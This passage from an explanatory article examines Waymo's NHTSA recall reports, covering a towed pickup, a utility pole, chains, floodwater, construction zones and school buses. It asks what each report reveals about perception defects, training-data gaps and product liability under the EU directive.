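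Being outside the ODD is a much weaker defence. The court also counted failures caused by foreseeable abuse by owners, such as poor maintenance. If a driver can switch on a motorway feature on a country road, a failure there might still count. A robotaxi passenger can't make that choice, but if the car drives into fog that its ODD excludes, it has failed to stay within its limits, which its manufacturer designed it to do.

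### The safety people may expect

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), concerns compensation rather than recalls. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The EU Product Liability Directive now expressly covers software as a product, including embedded and stand-alone software and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), recital 13 provides that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. A company that supplies only the detector could therefore face a claim alongside the carmaker.

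According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national legislation. The new rules apply to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after the 2026 date. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so for some years similar crashes may fall under different laws.

The test does not refer to training data. A published ODD might reduce what a passenger can expect in snow, but a pedestrian who has not read it can reasonably expect a driverless car on a city street to brake, even for someone in a carnival costume. A manufacturer would gain little by pointing out that its training images contained no such costume. The argument might even help the pedestrian, since the manufacturer would be admitting that the car was not trained to handle a foreseeable sight.

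### What a recall report contains

The best public records of such failures are the reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they recall vehicles for a safety defect. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several since 2024. The number of vehicles recalled has risen from 444 to 4,488 as the fleet has grown.

Each report has a field for the cause, which Waymo either left empty or filled with "not reported" in the six reports discussed in detail below. The defect descriptions and chronologies are more informative, but they don't mention training data or set out an ODD. Waymo was running the cars on these roads without drivers, so the roads were presumably inside the ODD, but it is harder to tell whether every circumstance was.

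In each report, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, which is consistent with either a programming mistake or a gap in the training data.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and neither caused injuries.

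In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, the stated problem is that the system may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. The steered rear axle kept the pickup at an angle, so it did not follow directly behind the tow truck. Perception seems to have found the pickup, since the system would otherwise have had no motion to predict. (Waymo dates its decision to file to February 2023, before the crash, which is presumably a slip for 2024.)

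The second collision shows that the failure was repeatable, as one would expect of two cars with the same software.

Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", so the training data may have contained none. The collision could have come from a predictor that had learned from ordinary traffic to expect a vehicle to move in the direction it faces, or from a hand-written rule that towed vehicles follow the vehicle in front. Waymo sent out new software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, but did not report whether the repair was a new rule, a retrained model or both.

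### A pole in an alley

On 21 May 2024, also in Phoenix, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, a collision of this kind requires four things at once:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
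- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided anyway.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. The score presumably estimates the harm from hitting an object, so that a car can drive over a paper bag but not a brick. If so, the perception system detected the pole but misjudged its properties, which is closer to a misclassification than to a missed detection.

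This is the only one of the early recalls in which Waymo names a perception output as part of the problem. It doesn't show that the training data were at fault. Utility poles are common, and a model could have been trained on thousands of them and still misjudged this one. Perhaps few of the poles in the training data stood in the roadway with no kerb in front of them, in which case the combination was unfamiliar even though the object was common.

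Waymo updated the software and the map. The map update added hard road edges near poles, which should keep a car away from a mapped pole even if the damage score is still wrong. It does not help with objects placed on the road after the map was updated.

### Gates and chains

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024 over collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. The agency cited seven collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. The sixteen collisions occurred between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused injuries. A year after the investigation began, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles. By then Waymo had installed the remedy, a software release from November 2024.

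Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected an object or how it responded to the detection, which leaves open whether perception failed at all. A chain across a driveway is a good candidate for an out-of-distribution input inside the ODD, because most driving images don't contain one. But a chain is also thin, and the sensors may pick up too little of it at a distance. More training images would not help much with that. The planner might also have treated a detected gate as something that would open.

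The last collision happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still distributing the new software. Waymo did not report whether that car had received it, so the collision doesn't show whether the repair worked.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Floodwater looks like an obvious case of missing training data because flooded roads are rare, water reflects its surroundings, and a deep flood can resemble a wet street.

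However, the car had detected the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as the car's behavior on faster roads, where it "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flood that it might not be able to cross. Perception therefore worked at least in part, and the main failure was in the response. Even if perception should also have established how deep the water was, a car that is unsure of the depth can still stop. This case is therefore not a perception defect caused by missing training data, although it would look like one in a photograph of the scene.

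In an unusual interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation" of 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing the final remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which the vehicles might meet a flooded, higher-speed road, which implies that those conditions had previously been within the scope. Waymo could have made the same kind of change if the cause were a gap in training data, so the narrower ODD is not evidence of what went wrong.

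NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in a letter that attributes the problem to "the software". The agency uses that word for both code and data.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

The freeway incidents of 2026 are the strongest candidates for a perception defect. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

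Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In it, Waymo writes that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a wrong decision about a zone the car had recognised, and the second a failure of perception. Waymo did not assign the seven Bay Area events to either explanation.

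The Phoenix events are clearer, because Waymo stated that the cars did not recognise the signs. The training data probably included some construction zones, since roadworks are common, but particular signs or arrangements of cones may have been missing. The cluster is a reason to investigate that possibility, but identifying the cause would require further tests.

The cars were on an ordinary freeway or ramp when they had to recognise the closure, so the task arose inside the ODD. This holds even if the construction zones were outside the ODD because the cars were not supposed to be in them.

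Waymo updated the software in June to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also made operational changes, such as more remote assistance. Driverless freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo had updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents. Wilkins also quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California Department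 of Motor Vehicles but linking to the recall report.

California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A state spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones but did not cite any finding about their cause. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

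### The same questions for each case

| Case | Inside the ODD? | What failed? | Evidence of missing training data? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towed pickup | Probably; not stated | Prediction | None | New software |
| Utility pole | Probably; not stated | Perception's damage score, together with the map | None | New software and a new map |
| Gates and chains | Probably; not stated | Detection or response | None | New software |
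| Flooded road | Yes, by implication | Response | None | Narrower scope of operation; final remedy pending |
| Construction zones and closed lanes | Probably; not stated | Recognition in Phoenix; recognition, priorities or both in the Bay Area | None | New software and operational changes in June; no freeway trips since November |

"None" means that the public record does not show whether the training data were complete. The remedies do not show this either, because a software release can contain rewritten code, newly trained parameters or both. The June update is the strongest hint of a gap in the training data, since developers often improve recognition by training on more images, but the update could instead have added a rule that a row of cones closes a lane.

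### School buses

A December 2025 recall involved Waymo cars that were passing school buses stopped with red lights flashing. Such a scene can mislead an observer about the cause, because they might guess that the detector had not learned to recognise the buses or their stop arms.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, instead attributes the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. The cars had recognised the buses and were stopping or had already stopped. But they were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the system in some cars determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before, but this behaviour appeared only with the new release, so the update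 had broken something that used to work.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. If the correction did fail, that is some evidence against the diagnosis behind it. The stated explanation may have been incomplete, or a different problem may have produced the same behaviour.

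In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, sees a pattern in Waymo's recalls over floods, school buses and construction zones. Each time, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, and further incidents followed. Koopman asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system covers most of the path from sensors to driving decisions, has made problems harder to fix. Koopman offers no evidence for that explanation, and the recall reports don't describe how Waymo's models are trained. There is also less evidence of the pattern for floods, because Waymo's report describes only one event, although its reference to "additional" restrictions suggests that some were already in place.

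### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo discussed comparative risk with NHTSA during the investigation of gates and chains. Before the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses. According to Rivers, the company also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Such comparisons are somewhat relevant to the legal test, since courts consider the failure rates of comparable components and vehicles. It is less clear whether a human driver counts as a comparable component. Even if the overall figure is right, it doesn't rule out a particular defect. A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still keep driving into closed lanes. Waymo filed the recalls despite its safety record.

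### Defects without a known cause

NHTSA handled these filings as safety recalls, although they are not court judgments and Waymo described several of them as meeting its reporting obligations. A regulator can treat a failure as a safety defect without deciding whether code or data caused it. NHTSA did not need to decide whether the towed pickup exposed a bad rule or a gap in the training data, because either would create the same risk to other road users. California likewise based its freeway ban on what the cars had done.

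This makes the law easier to enforce but the recall record less useful to engineers. The reports don't contain enough information to count the recalls caused by missing training data. Testers at another company can still use them as a source of test cases, for example by staging a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. If their own system fails, they will have to find out for themselves whether adding such scenes to the training data fixes the problem.
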